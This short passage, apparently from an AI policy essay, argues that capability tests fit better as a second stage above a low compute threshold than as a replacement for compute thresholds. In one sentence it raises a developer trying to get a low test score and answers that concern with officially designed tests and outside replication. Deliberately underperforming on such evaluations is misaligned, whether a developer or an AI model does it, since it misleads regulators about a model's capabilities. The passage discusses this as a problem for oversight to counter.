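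Capability tests are therefore more promising as a second stage than as a replacement for compute thresholds. A law could require tests for every model above a fairly low compute threshold and use the results to decide which further duties apply. A developer could still try to get a low score, but officials would have designed the test and an outside evaluator could repeat it.
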